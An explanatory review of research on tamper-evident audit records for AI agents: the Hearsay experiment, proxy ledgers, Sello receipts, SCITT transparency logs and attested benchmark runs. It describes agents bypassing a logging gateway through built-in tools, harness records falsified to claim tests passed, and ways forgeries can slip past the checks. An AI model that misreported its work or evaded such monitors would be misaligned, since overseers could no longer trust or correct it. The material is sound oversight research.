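Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Kamimura's draft, by contrast, says that auditors should be able to prove they have received every record. The Merkle proofs it relies on can show that nobody removed a record after registration, but they cannot reveal an event that nobody registered.

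An agent can bypass a recorder without a clever attacker if it has other tools it can use. Kodathala connected two agent programs to the gateway but left their built-in tools for files, web pages and system commands switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. A log kept at the gateway would have had no entry for the action and no gap in its numbering.

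Kodathala recommends switching off the overlapping tools, making the gateway the agent's only route to the network, and storing passwords on the gateway so the agent can't use them elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in protected hardware that can prove which program it loaded, but they haven't built this. An auditor who doubts that the four-entry log is complete can ask for the database's own record of deletions, as long as the agent had no permission to change it.

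## The Hearsay experiment: whether an agent's own record can be checked

The only log of an agent's run usually comes from its harness, the software that runs the agent and calls tools for it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, tested how much such a log is worth to someone who did not watch the run. The title refers to the courtroom rule that stops people from proving their case by quoting their own earlier statements. The team registered its experiments in advance and lists the predictions that failed, which were 11 of the 59 made for the later experiments.

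### What sixteen frameworks keep

The team first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. It found no append-only log that an outsider could check against something the harness had not written.

Thirteen frameworks kept nothing an outsider could check. Each had no lasting record, saved the session only so the agent could resume it, or changed old entries in normal use. The other three (cline, moatless-tools and deepseek-harness) each kept an append-only audit log, but the harness itself writes the log, so a reader has to trust the harness.

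Claude Sonnet 5 did the scoring in three separate passes and had to quote a file and line for each score. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated the survey and also found no framework that met the standard. Two human annotators re-scored 33 other entries in the survey and agreed with the model on 26 (78.8 per cent), just short of the 80 per cent the team had set in advance. None of those entries concerned audit logs, so this check is little evidence for or against the main finding. The survey also excludes products without public source code, such as Claude Code, which may keep better records.

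### A valid chain over a false record

Dai and colleagues tested what a hash chain would catch by making a harness falsify its own record while it was running. They used aider, a coding assistant, and changed its function for saving the model's replies. In 14 runs, aider never saved the first reply. In another 14, it added a statement the model had never made, claiming that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and that "every test passes".

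The hash chain over aider's record still verified in all 28 runs, and a checkpoint would not have exposed the problem either, because the record was false from the start.

Claude Sonnet 5 then read these records. When asked what had happened, it quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. When asked directly whether the record was faithful, it rejected all 14 and identified the invented statement, which had no test output to support it. It did much worse on records with missing replies, calling 7 of 14 unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records.

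### Tool calls that SWE-agent forgot

A record can also be incomplete without any tampering. In 28 runs of the research harness SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, the saved records were missing 37 of the model's 412 tool calls. The missing calls came from 19 of the runs.

In 21 cases, the model had sent several calls at once, which SWE-agent rejects. Another 14 calls contained a time-limit setting that it doesn't accept, and two remain unexplained. SWE-agent sent the model error messages asking it to try again, but saved neither those messages nor the rejected calls.

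SWE-agent discarded the refused calls, so these gaps did not hide completed actions. But an auditor may also want to know what an agent attempted. If a harness refused a command to delete a customer database and did not log the request, the record would contain no sign of the attempt.

The problem depends partly on the model. By a slightly stricter count, misleading gaps or entries appeared in 15 of the 28 SWE-agent records with GPT-5.5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 4 of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5.

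### How well readers spot alterations

In the main experiment, five harnesses each attempted fourteen coding tasks twice, which produced 140 records. Eight tasks used small programs and synthetic data to recreate faults from real incidents. The other six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Every run used Claude Sonnet 5.

The team then made altered copies of the 115 records that contained a suitable entry. It deleted an entry in 46, rewrote one in 28 and added a false one in 41. It refined the method until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5 per cent of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

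Three models and twenty people then judged the copies. No person saw both copies of the same record, and the models read the two copies in separate sessions. Three people judged each copy, and the majority decided.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged | Deletions found | Rewrites found | False entries found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
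| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| People | 36.5% | 9.6% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five untouched records. If one record in a hundred were altered, about one in fifty of Gemini's alarms would be correct. Claude Sonnet 5 had the fewest false alarms, but at that rate fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be correct.

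The team shortened the records by replacing repeated text with placeholders, and this raised Gemini's false-alarm rate by about ten percentage points. But some alterations were easier to detect than a careful forger's would be, because the team left the error messages in place when it changed a test's verdict from failed to passed.

### Right answers with little proof

The models were much better at explaining what had been wrong with the code. From the record, Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91 per cent of runs, DeepSeek in 81 per cent and Gemini in 74 per cent. From the final code alone, none of them exceeded 17 per cent. These scores may be too high, because a panel of three models graded the answers. In a sample of 25 answers based on the records, the panel accepted 18 and human graders accepted 12.

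The examiners also had to quote passages to support their answers, and software traced each quotation to its source. A quotation counted as corroborated if it came from tool output or from material outside the harness, but not if it came from the agent's own commentary. In one record, a tool reported that a test file was unchanged, and the agent then wrote that all checks had passed. Only a quotation from the tool's report would count as corroborated.

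| Examiner | Quotations it called corroborated | Quotations that were corroborated | Quotations from material the harness did not write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.7% | 68.8% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2% | 41.1% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.0% | 48.4% | 16.1% |

An auditor who uses a model to read logs therefore shouldn't rely on the model's own account of how well the evidence supports its conclusions. Even the corroborated share is a generous estimate, because the harness could have changed the tool output it saved.

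The low figures in the last column partly reflect the design. Only two files came from outside the harness, the output of the failing test before the run and a list of the final code changes. They help establish the fault and the repair but provide little evidence of what the agent did in between. When GPT-5.5 drove the agents and produced shorter records, the two files made up more of the evidence, and Claude Sonnet 5's share rose to 29.0 per cent.

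### Adding a second writer

Dai and colleagues propose that a second writer, a party or program outside the harness, should keep its own record of the same events. They routed all traffic between the harness and the model through a proxy, a program that passed each message on and saved a copy in an append-only ledger.

Software then splits both records into units. A unit is one reply from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output as the harness sent it to the model. If L is the set of units in the ledger and R the set in the harness's record, the two comparisons are

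omissions = L − R, fabrications = R − L.

The omission check looks for units that passed through the proxy but are missing from the harness's record. The fabrication check looks for units in the record that never passed through the proxy, so it also catches rewritten entries. In the aider test, the omission check found all 14 missing replies and the fabrication check found all 14 invented statements.

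As the harness's record grows, the ledger also keeps copies of it, which expose later edits as a checkpoint does. The basic system takes about 230 lines of code, plus a short set of rules for reading each harness's file format.

The team wrote the first rules with the 115 altered copies from the main experiment in view, so it needed new records for a fair test. It made further alterations to records from runs with other models:

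| Model and harnesses | Deletions found | Rewrites found | False entries found | Total found | Clean records flagged by the fabrication check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, all five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 4 of 115; 1 after a rule change |
| GPT-5.5, aider and both SWE-agent versions | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, cline and opencode | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

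The 64 of 66 result is the best evidence in the study, because the team had fixed the rules before any of those records existed. The fabrication check also flagged all 199 clean records when the team deliberately compared them with ledgers from different tasks, so the absence of false alarms does not mean that the check accepts anything.

The "0 of 84" covers only the fabrication check. The omission check flagged 15 of the same 84 records, all from SWE-agent and all because tool calls really were missing. It also flagged 6 clean cline records, because cline had stored long files in shortened form. For opencode, the script chosen in advance found only 3 of 8 deletions because it could not read the exported database properly. The table uses a later correction that found all 8.

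Giving the model examiners the ledger hardly changed how often they named the fault, but they quoted more material from outside the harness. The increase was 12.4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.2 for each of the others.

### Exemptions and the gaps they leave

A harness legitimately saves some text that it never sends to the model. For example, if a run ends just after a tool finishes, the harness has no need to send the tool's output back to the model. The team added seven exemptions for such cases, all based on an entry's place or form rather than its subject.

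Only three of the seven exemptions were listed before the DeepSeek records were read. With only those three, the fabrication check would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean records, 27 of them from SWE-agent. The later GPT-5.5 tests suggest that the full set still works when the same harness runs a different model. A company with a different harness would have to write new rules and would probably get many false alarms at first.

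A forger can also exploit the exemptions. The check missed two of the 66 alterations. One was a deleted entry. The other changed the last tool output from "FAILED" to "PASSED", and the check ignored it because the harness had never sent that output to the model. This second miss is serious because a dishonest operator would probably want to change the final test result more than any other line.

The team also had DeepSeek attack the system. They gave it the rules and the contents of the ledger and asked for one fabrication that would pass in each of 100 records. All 65 attempts that added new text failed. All 35 that repeated something the model had really said earlier passed under the original rules, since the ledger already contained the words. After the first 50 attempts, the team wrote a stricter rule. It stopped all 19 repetitions among the next 50, even though the attacker knew the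 rule, but it also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 clean cline records.

A harness can also give the model false information and write the same thing in its record, in which case the ledger will match the record. To test this, the team made mini-SWE-agent, a smaller version of SWE-agent, report failed tests as passed. The false report appeared in 11 of 14 runs. Comparing the texts could not expose it, but the sandbox's log of running programs could. Programs return an exit code that signals success or failure, and checking these codes flagged all 11 false reports and none of 14 honest runs. A second writer therefore needs to record what happens on the computer as well as what passes over the connection to the model.

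### What the second writer cannot see

The whole experiment ran in a sandbox, on coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes. Software tests give clear results that a program can check. An agent that negotiates with suppliers by email for three weeks leaves fewer such results, and the study offers no evidence about how well the method would work for that kind of task.

The results also depend on the ledger's entries being genuine. In the original 140 runs, each harness had access to the ledger's database and could have added entries in the second writer's name, though none did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the team gave the two writers separate accounts and closed every network route except the proxy, which no connection bypassed.

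These barriers restrain the harness but not the company that runs both writers. Such a company could put the same invented exchange into the record and the ledger, and the two would agree. The team did not test this kind of collusion, but it found a possible defence in the copies of the model calls stored by the company that supplied GPT-5.5. For aider and the two SWE-agent versions, all 708 copies matched the proxy's log byte for byte. For cline and opencode, the supplier returned only 426 of 584 copies, although all of those matched too.

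The second writer misses actions that leave no trace at the points it monitors. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which measures how often coding agents exceed their instructions, notes that monitoring typed system commands misses files that an agent reads or edits with its built-in tools. It therefore adds the agent's official stream of events, but this again relies on the agent's software to report on itself. *AgentSight* (2025) is more independent because it monitors the agent from inside the operating system, without changing the agent, and links messages sent to the model with their effects on the machine. Dai and colleagues call it the closest earlier system to theirs, which adds the comparison with the harness's own record.

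Even an observer inside the operating system sees only its own machine. If an agent asks a bank to make a payment, the observer can record the request and the reply, but not what happened to the money.

### A second writer in ordinary use

When an agent works across several companies, the other parties could keep the missing records. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and each outside service record their own part of an interaction. A shared identifier would link the records, and a store separate from the agent would hold them.

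The draft gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user's agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's agent. By comparing all the records, an investigator could see where the request for a cheap fare got lost. Like Sharif's proposal, this is an individual Internet-Draft, and it describes an architecture rather than a tested system.

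Within one company, the security department or an outside auditor could run the proxy. The auditor would be better if the dispute might involve the company itself. The draft also allows each agent's operator to keep its own store and exchange records with the other side, but says this requires more trust in the operator.

The technical overhead is modest. In the experiment, the proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the harness's record, and 2.78 times as much in the form the team used.

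The loss of privacy is likely to be a bigger drawback. Dai and colleagues used synthetic data and public code, but a hospital's agent would send patients' messages to the model, and the ledger would contain a second full copy of them. More people could read the messages, and an intruder would have another place to steal them from. The experiment's ledger also does not allow deletions, so the hospital would have to keep the text outside it, as the Agent Flight Recorder does.

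In a stricter version, the second writer would keep only keyed hashes of the text. The two checks could still compare exact copies, but a harmless difference in spacing or a shortened file would look like an alteration. If an entry were missing, the auditor would know that something had passed between the harness and the model but couldn't read it.

The model's supplier already receives the traffic, so its copies would not expose the messages to another company. But the supplier would have to keep those copies long enough for an investigation, and hospitals often ask suppliers to delete such data as soon as possible.

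## Sello and SCITT: receipts from the other party, published in a shared log

The Hearsay experiment required building a second writer and placing it next to the agent, but the companies whose services an agent calls already receive those calls on their own machines. When an agent deletes a table, for example, the agent's operator can't edit what the database company saw. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that such companies sign a receipt for every call. In his protocol, Sello, the service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. He compares this to Apple's Find My network, where strangers' iPhones report the position of a lost tag in a form that only the tag's owner can decrypt.

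The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher. He has published working code but says no service has adopted Sello.

### One call from token to receipt

Suppose that a shop rents an agent from a software firm, which runs it on the firm's servers, and that a separate company hosts the shop's customer database. The shop is the agent's owner and the software firm its operator. One call would go like this:

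1. The shop creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private key. Whoever issues the agent's access token puts the shop's public key into the token, with the addresses of the logs to use, and signs it.
2. The agent calls the database service and presents the token.
3. The service checks the token's signature and reads the shop's public key. The operator can't substitute its own key without breaking the signature.
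4. The service deletes the table or refuses.
5. It writes a short record of the type of action, the hashes of the input and output, the outcome and the time.
6. It encrypts the record with the shop's public key, signs the result with its own private key and sends this receipt to the log.
7. The log's keeper adds the receipt and returns a proof that it is there.

Weeks later, the shop retrieves and checks the receipts without the operator's involvement. It hashes its copy of the token and asks the log for every receipt with that hash. For each receipt, it checks the proof, looks up the service's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the record.

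The shop now knows that a database call succeeded at a certain time, but it has only hashes of the command and the reply. If the agent's own log contains the command, the shop can hash it and compare the result with the recorded hash. A mismatch would show that the agent's log is wrong, but not what the agent ran. Services may add their own fields to the record, and the name of the deleted table would be a sensible one.

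The shop also needs a copy of every token, because if the operator obtains a second token for the same agent and doesn't mention it, the shop won't know which hash to search for. The issuer must also be honest, an assumption Figuera does not list. An issuer that works for the operator could put the operator's encryption key into the token from the start.

The cryptography takes little time or storage. On an Apple M2 laptop, the service took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and the owner took 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Each receipt is 467 bytes, regardless of the action's size. At the measured speed for batches, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. But Figuera used a stand-in log inside the same program, so these times exclude the time needed to communicate with a real log. He suggests that the service answer the agent first and submit the receipt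 afterwards. A crash between the two steps could then lose the receipt for an action that happened.

### When receipts are missing or false

Figuera's attacker controls the agent, the operator's servers and the network path. This attacker still cannot sign as the database company, so it cannot forge the company's receipts. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest. The shop can still end up with a poor record:

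| Situation | What the shop finds | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The database company doesn't use Sello | No receipt | A law, contract or payment system that requires receipts |
| The database company colludes with the operator | A false receipt with a valid signature | Receipts from other services involved in the same action |
| The agent acts only on the operator's machines | No receipt | Records from those machines |
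| A thief has the service's signing key | Forged receipts that verify | Revocation of the key |
| The log's keeper returns ten of twenty receipts | Ten valid receipts and no visible gap | Searching a full copy of the log, or several logs |

The top row describes every service today. Figuera asks why a service would issue receipts and answers that "they wouldn't". He hopes that regulators will require receipts, that payment systems for agents will pay only services that issue them, or that customers will pay more for such services. Until most services take part, the shop can infer almost nothing from a missing receipt.

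Figuera sketches a remedy for agents that avoid outside services. Chosen services would send regular "heartbeat" receipts whether or not the agent calls them, and missing heartbeats would suggest that somebody is blocking receipts. The heartbeats would not expose an agent that copies customer data from one of the operator's disks to another, because they would continue as normal.

His treatment of stolen keys is more convincing. A thief can write any date into a forged receipt, so the owner ignores that date and uses the time the log accepted the receipt. If the service revokes its key as of 20 May, the owner rejects every receipt the log accepted from that moment on. Forgeries the log accepted between the theft and the revocation still pass.

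Figuera says that Sello's reference log, Sigstore's Rekor, may need extra software to search by token hash. Anyone can also read the token hash and the identity of the signing service, so a competitor could count how often a token appears and see which services its agent uses, though not what the agent did there.

Figuera says that none of the seven similar systems he compared has all four of Sello's main features: signing by the receiving service, encryption to the owner, a public log and search by the owner. His table gives Signet, one of the seven, no credit for signing by the receiver, although he describes a tool server in Signet as holding its own key and signing its responses. The combination may still be new, but signing by the receiver is less unusual than the table suggests.

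### Registering an evaluation report with SCITT

Sello needs a log that strangers are willing to rely on. In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a general design for such logs, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), as RFC 9943. The RFC, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), takes its examples from software, but the log can accept signed statements about anything. Unlike the individual drafts by Sharif and Kamimura, it has IETF consensus and is a Proposed Standard.

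The hospital that wants to buy a model for sorting patients' messages could ask for a registered test report. The roles would be:

| SCITT term | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The test laboratory |
| Signed statement | The laboratory's report or its hash, with the laboratory's signature |
| Transparency service | The organisation that keeps the log |
| Registration policy | The log keeper's rules for accepting statements |
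| Receipt | The log keeper's signed proof that the statement is in the log |
| Relying party | The hospital |

Registration would take these steps:

1. The laboratory hashes its report, because the appendix contains patients' messages that it may not send to outsiders. It puts the hash into a statement, names itself as issuer and the model as subject, and signs.
2. The seller submits the statement. The standard lets someone other than the issuer do this.
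3. The transparency service checks the laboratory's signature against its list of trusted keys and certificates.
4. It applies its registration policy. The policy might admit only accredited laboratories and only statements that include a hash of the model.
5. It adds the statement to the log as entry 8 and returns a receipt.
6. The seller attaches the receipt and sends everything to the hospital.
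7. The hospital hashes the report, compares the result with the statement, and checks the laboratory's signature and the receipt. It can do this offline.

The service must also record its registration policy in the log, so an auditor with access can check whether the service followed its own rules when it accepted the report.

The receipt proves that the laboratory's key signed this statement and that the service accepted it. The laboratory can't then quietly withdraw the statement. If it finds a mistake in June, it can register a correction under the same issuer and subject, but the March report stays in the log. The hospital has to look for corrections, because the March receipt still verifies, much as a revoked credential still has a valid signature.

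Birkholz and colleagues allow one exception to this permanence. If someone steals the service's signing key, the service may roll its log back to a point before the theft. This would also remove genuine entries made after that point, so the hospital should keep its own copy of the report, the statement and the receipt.

Registration does not guarantee that a report is true or that the set of reports is complete. Birkholz and colleagues write that it "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". They list confirming that a source has provided a complete history of statements about a component as one use, but acknowledge in their security section that issuers may register some statements and withhold others. The log can therefore give the hospital a complete history only of what people chose to register. The standard advises accepting no statement without a receipt from a trusted service. This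 forces the seller to register the reports it wants to use, but the seller can still withhold bad ones.

### Proofs for one entry and for a growing log

The receipt in step 5 contains the log's size, the position of the entry and a few hashes. The hospital can use these to recompute the root of the log's Merkle tree. In the version that SCITT's examples use, the keeper hashes an entry e as H(0x00 ‖ e) and a pair of hashes as H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right). The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

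For a log of eight entries, let A be the combined hash of entries 1 to 4, B the combined hash of entries 5 and 6, and C the hash of entry 7. The receipt for entry 8 contains C, B and A. The hospital hashes the laboratory's statement and works upwards:

h_8 = H(0x00 ‖ e_8)

D = H(0x01 ‖ C ‖ h_8), which covers entries 7 and 8

E = H(0x01 ‖ B ‖ D), which covers entries 5 to 8

root_8 = H(0x01 ‖ A ‖ E)

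The verifier then checks that the service's signature fits root_8. Any change to the statement would produce a different root. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), the companion standard for the receipts, recommends leaving the root out of the receipt. The verifier then has to compute it and can't mistakenly accept a valid signature on a root that doesn't belong to the entry.

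This is an inclusion proof. In a log of n entries, it needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes, because each hash takes the calculation up one level and each level has half as many values as the one below. A log of eight entries needs three hashes, and a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs twenty, which total 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose that the hospital noted the root when the log had six entries:

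root_6 = H(0x01 ‖ A ‖ B)

Now the log has eight. The keeper sends B, D and A. The hospital first recomputes root_6 from A and B and compares it with its note. Then it computes

root_8 = H(0x01 ‖ A ‖ H(0x01 ‖ B ‖ D))

and compares that with the new signed root. The same A and B went into both calculations, so the first six entries are the same in both logs, and the only additions are in D. If the keeper had rewritten entry 5 in the meantime, B would be different and could not produce both roots.

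Laurie gives an upper limit of ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes for such a proof, where n is the log's newer size. In an example from Steele and colleagues, the proof for a log that grew from 20 to 104 entries has six hashes. For a log of about a million entries, 21 would always be enough, so the hospital can check every day, without downloading the log, that nobody has rewritten it.

### Two histories of the same log

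As with a hash chain, a dishonest keeper can maintain two histories. Suppose entry 5 is another laboratory's report, in which the same model failed. The keeper shows the regulator the real log, but builds a second tree for the hospital in which entry 5 is something harmless, and signs that root too. Both customers receive valid inclusion proofs and, as the logs grow, valid consistency proofs, each within its own tree. Engineers call this a split view or equivocation.

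Laurie admits that a log can get around the checks in Certificate Transparency in this way, and concludes that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. SCITT forbids split views but lets each service decide how to prevent them. It also requires inclusion proofs but leaves consistency proofs optional, so a customer should ask for both before relying on a log.

The log's users can expose a split view through gossip, which means passing on the signed roots they have received. If the hospital and the regulator hold different roots for eight entries, the keeper's two signatures prove that it showed them different logs. If one holds the root for eight entries and the other for twelve, they ask the keeper for a consistency proof, which it cannot produce. But gossip works only if the two users, or people who have heard from them, eventually talk to each other.

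Witnesses act earlier. A witness is an outside organisation that keeps a record of the last root it signed, and signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Customers refuse any root with too few witness signatures.

If customers require signatures from t of n witnesses, two conflicting roots need 2t signatures in total, so at least 2t − n witnesses would have to sign both. With five witnesses and four required signatures, at least three witnesses would have to break their rule by signing both roots. If only two signatures were required, the keeper could show one tree to two witnesses and the other tree to two different ones, and both trees would have enough signatures without any witness acting dishonestly. Figuera makes witnesses part of Sello but does not say how many signatures an owner should require.

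Witnesses check that nobody has changed the log's earlier entries but don't read them, so they would sign the root of a log full of invented test scores.

### AIREP's witnessed records of single decisions

A witness can also sign the latest hash of a company's private log without using a public log. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) describes an experimental format that does this for individual decisions by AI systems. The witness signs the chain's identity and length, the number and hash of its latest record, and the time. The result is a checkpoint like the Agent Flight Recorder's, but signed by a named outsider.

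Abak separates four events that ordinary logs tend to merge. His "Control" records concern instructions, not safeguards of the kind an auditor tests. If the shop's agent may delete old test data, the records might be:

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | A rule permits the deletion of the test data |
| Control | The gateway reports that it sent the instruction, or the database service reports that it received it |
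| Execution | The database software reports that it ran the deletion |
| Effect | An observer reports which tables are left |

The Control record contains a hash of the authorised action, and the Execution record contains a hash of the action that ran. If the agent was allowed to delete the test data but deleted the customer table instead, the two hashes differ. If the Execution record is absent, Abak's software marks the comparison as lacking evidence and does not count it as a pass. An add-on for evaluation results likewise does not count a test as a pass if nobody ran it.

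AIREP has three levels of assurance. The lowest requires a record to have the right form and a correct hash, which a forger can also produce. The middle level adds a signature from a producer whose key the verifier accepts. The highest requires an accepted witness to have signed a recent head of the chain, which lets the verifier detect whether someone has cut off records that the witness had already covered.

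Abak concedes that a record at any level can still be false. A dishonest witness can sign two different heads of the same chain, and AIREP has no gossip or shared log that would reveal it. In Sello the receiving service writes the record, whereas in AIREP the operator may have written the records at all four levels.

The evidence for AIREP comes mostly from tests run by Abak, who is also an independent researcher. All 54 commands of a release check succeeded. One outside developer built a verifier, and its results matched the expected ones in 17 of 18 cases. According to the project, the expected result was wrong in the remaining case. Abak reports no speed measurements and no outside security audit.

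### DigiNotar and the certificates nobody could look up

Website certificates show what a shared log can achieve when other parties require it. A browser accepts a certificate if any authority on its list has signed it. In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and produced more than 500 false certificates. One was valid for Google's sites, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of Gmail users in Iran.

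DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not warn the public. It missed the false certificate for Google, which was discovered at the end of August after a user in Iran reported a warning in his browser. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt within weeks.

The signature on the Google certificate was valid because it came from DigiNotar's own system, and Google had nowhere to look for certificates issued in its name. Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency in response to such cases. Its logs could have shortened the weeks before Google found out, though they would not have stopped the intruder.

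However, an intruder will not voluntarily log a false certificate, so the system works only if browsers refuse certificates that lack proof of logging. Laurie expects this to give certificate authorities a strong reason to log the certificates they issue. Buyers of AI systems could similarly encourage registration by refusing unregistered test reports.

### Registering the test before it starts

Certificate authorities can log a certificate before they issue it. The authority submits a preliminary version, the log returns a signed timestamp, and the authority can include that timestamp in the final certificate. A test laboratory could log its reports the same way.

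Before the test, the laboratory would register a plan containing the hash of the model, the hash of the test messages, the 98 per cent pass mark and a reporting deadline. The final report would have to include the plan's hash and receipt. In the hospital's case, the seller ran six tests in March and showed only the last. The laboratory would have had to register each plan before anyone knew the score, so the log would contain six plans and one result, and the hospital could ask about the other five.

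The seller would have good reason to look for a way around the rule:

| Evasion | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Run the test privately and register a plan only once the model passes | The laboratory keeps the test messages secret and uses them only after the plan has a receipt |
| Alter one weight before each attempt, so that every plan has a different model hash | The plan also names the seller and the product |
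| Spread the plans over several logs or laboratories | The hospital names one log in its tender and searches it by product |
| Call a failed test a technical fault | The laboratory registers the reason and keeps the raw output |

Keeping the test messages secret is the most important of these measures and the hardest to maintain. After five attempts, the seller may have learnt enough from the scores to tune the model to the test. The laboratory could draw fresh messages for each attempt, at greater cost, and put only their hash in the public plan.

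Medicine has had such a rule since 2005, when leading journals began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. Researchers want to publish, so they have a reason to register. A hospital that buys one model a year has less influence over sellers than a journal has over researchers, but a purchasing association or a regulator would have more.

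The rule does not stop a laboratory that is willing to lie. It could register a plan on 1 March, wait two weeks without running anything, and then register a made-up score of 98.6 per cent. The log would show a plan and a matching result in the right order.

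## Attestable Audits: a benchmark run inside protected hardware

A made-up score can carry a valid signature, a date and an entry in a public log. A laboratory can make such a score harder to pass off as real by running the test on a processor that signs a statement about the program it has loaded. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge describe a way to do this for language models, and they built a prototype.

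The test runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine and encrypts its memory, so that the machine's owner can't see or change what happens inside. The enclave also lets the developer keep its weights secret from the auditor, and lets the auditor keep the test questions secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model on them. Each side sends encrypted files that only the program inside can open.

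### From the chip to the hospital

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, define the roles in remote attestation. The IETF published this document in 2023, and its first author also led the SCITT standard. If the hospital's seller had its model tested in an enclave, the roles would be:

| Role | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|
| Attester | The machine that runs the test |
| Endorser | The chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the machine's signing key |
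| Reference value provider | The publisher of the test software, which states what its hash should be |
| Verifier | A service that checks the machine's evidence |
| Relying party | The hospital, which decides whether to accept the result |

A typical exchange has these steps:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware measures the software, which means that it hashes each component before running it. It combines the hashes in a register, r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(component)), so the final value depends on every component and on their order, as in a hash chain.
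2. The verifier sends the machine a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The hardware signs the register, the nonce and any extra data that the program supplies, using a key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, the nonce against the one it sent, and the register against the reference value.
5. The verifier signs its verdict, and the hospital reads it.

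The seller can collect the verdict once and show it to many customers, an arrangement Birkholz and colleagues compare to a passport. Or the hospital can send the machine's evidence to the verifier, as an employer sends an applicant's details for a background check.

A matching nonce proves that the machine signed after the verifier sent the number, but the machine may have stored the signed values earlier. If the hospital sends a nonce in October, it learns that the machine signed something in October, but the test could still date from March. Many enclaves also lack a trusted clock. The date of a test therefore has to come from another source, such as a timestamping service or a transparency log.

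### Three protocols for one model

Schnabl and colleagues divide the work into three protocols: preparing the model, auditing it and serving it to users. Each protocol starts with a fresh enclave that creates a new key pair. The hardware signs the public key together with the measurement of the program, so anyone can check which program holds the private key before sending it a secret.

The first protocol shrinks the model, because large models may not fit into an enclave. The developer encrypts its model M and sends it to the enclave. The enclave quantises it to a smaller version M_q, and the hardware signs the hashes of both. The developer gets M_q back, and the signed pair of hashes goes into a transparency log. The signed pair would link the quantised model to its original without anyone having to repeat the conversion. Liu and Tsai found that popular quantised models lack this link.

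The developer sends M_q, and the auditor sends test code and data that it has agreed with a regulator. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox so that malicious code in either party's files can't interfere with the rest of the program. The enclave then publishes one overall result R and shuts down.

Another enclave serves users. It downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own. The provider loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the expected one. A nurse who sends the model a patient's message receives the reply with a signed statement about the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. If the reply is dangerous, the hospital can prove to a regulator which model produced it. Unlike Bruckner's behavioural fingerprints, an attested service gives a definite answer about which model was used, but the provider has to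 agree to run it.

| Protocol | What the hardware signs, besides the program's measurement | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Hashes of M and M_q | This program made M_q from M |
| Audit | Hashes of M_q and of the test code and data | This program ran this test on M_q |
| Serve | Hash of the model, p, x and R | This model gave reply x to prompt p |

The audit's row does not contain the result, R. According to the paper's text, the attestation binds R, but the pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes R separately. In a system built that way, someone who intercepted the message could change a result of 96.8 to 98.6 and the signature would still verify. The omission is probably a mistake, since the same pseudocode also makes the error of decrypting the auditor's files with the developer's key. Adding R to the signed data would fix the omission.

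### What the prototype cost

The prototype uses AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, which run on ordinary processors without a graphics processor (GPU). Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions, XSum asks for summaries of news articles, and ToxicChat contains users' messages that may provoke toxic replies. The team ran the same prompts in the enclave, on two ordinary processors, and on a GPU. The model had 16-bit weights on the GPU and 4-bit weights in the other runs.

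| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
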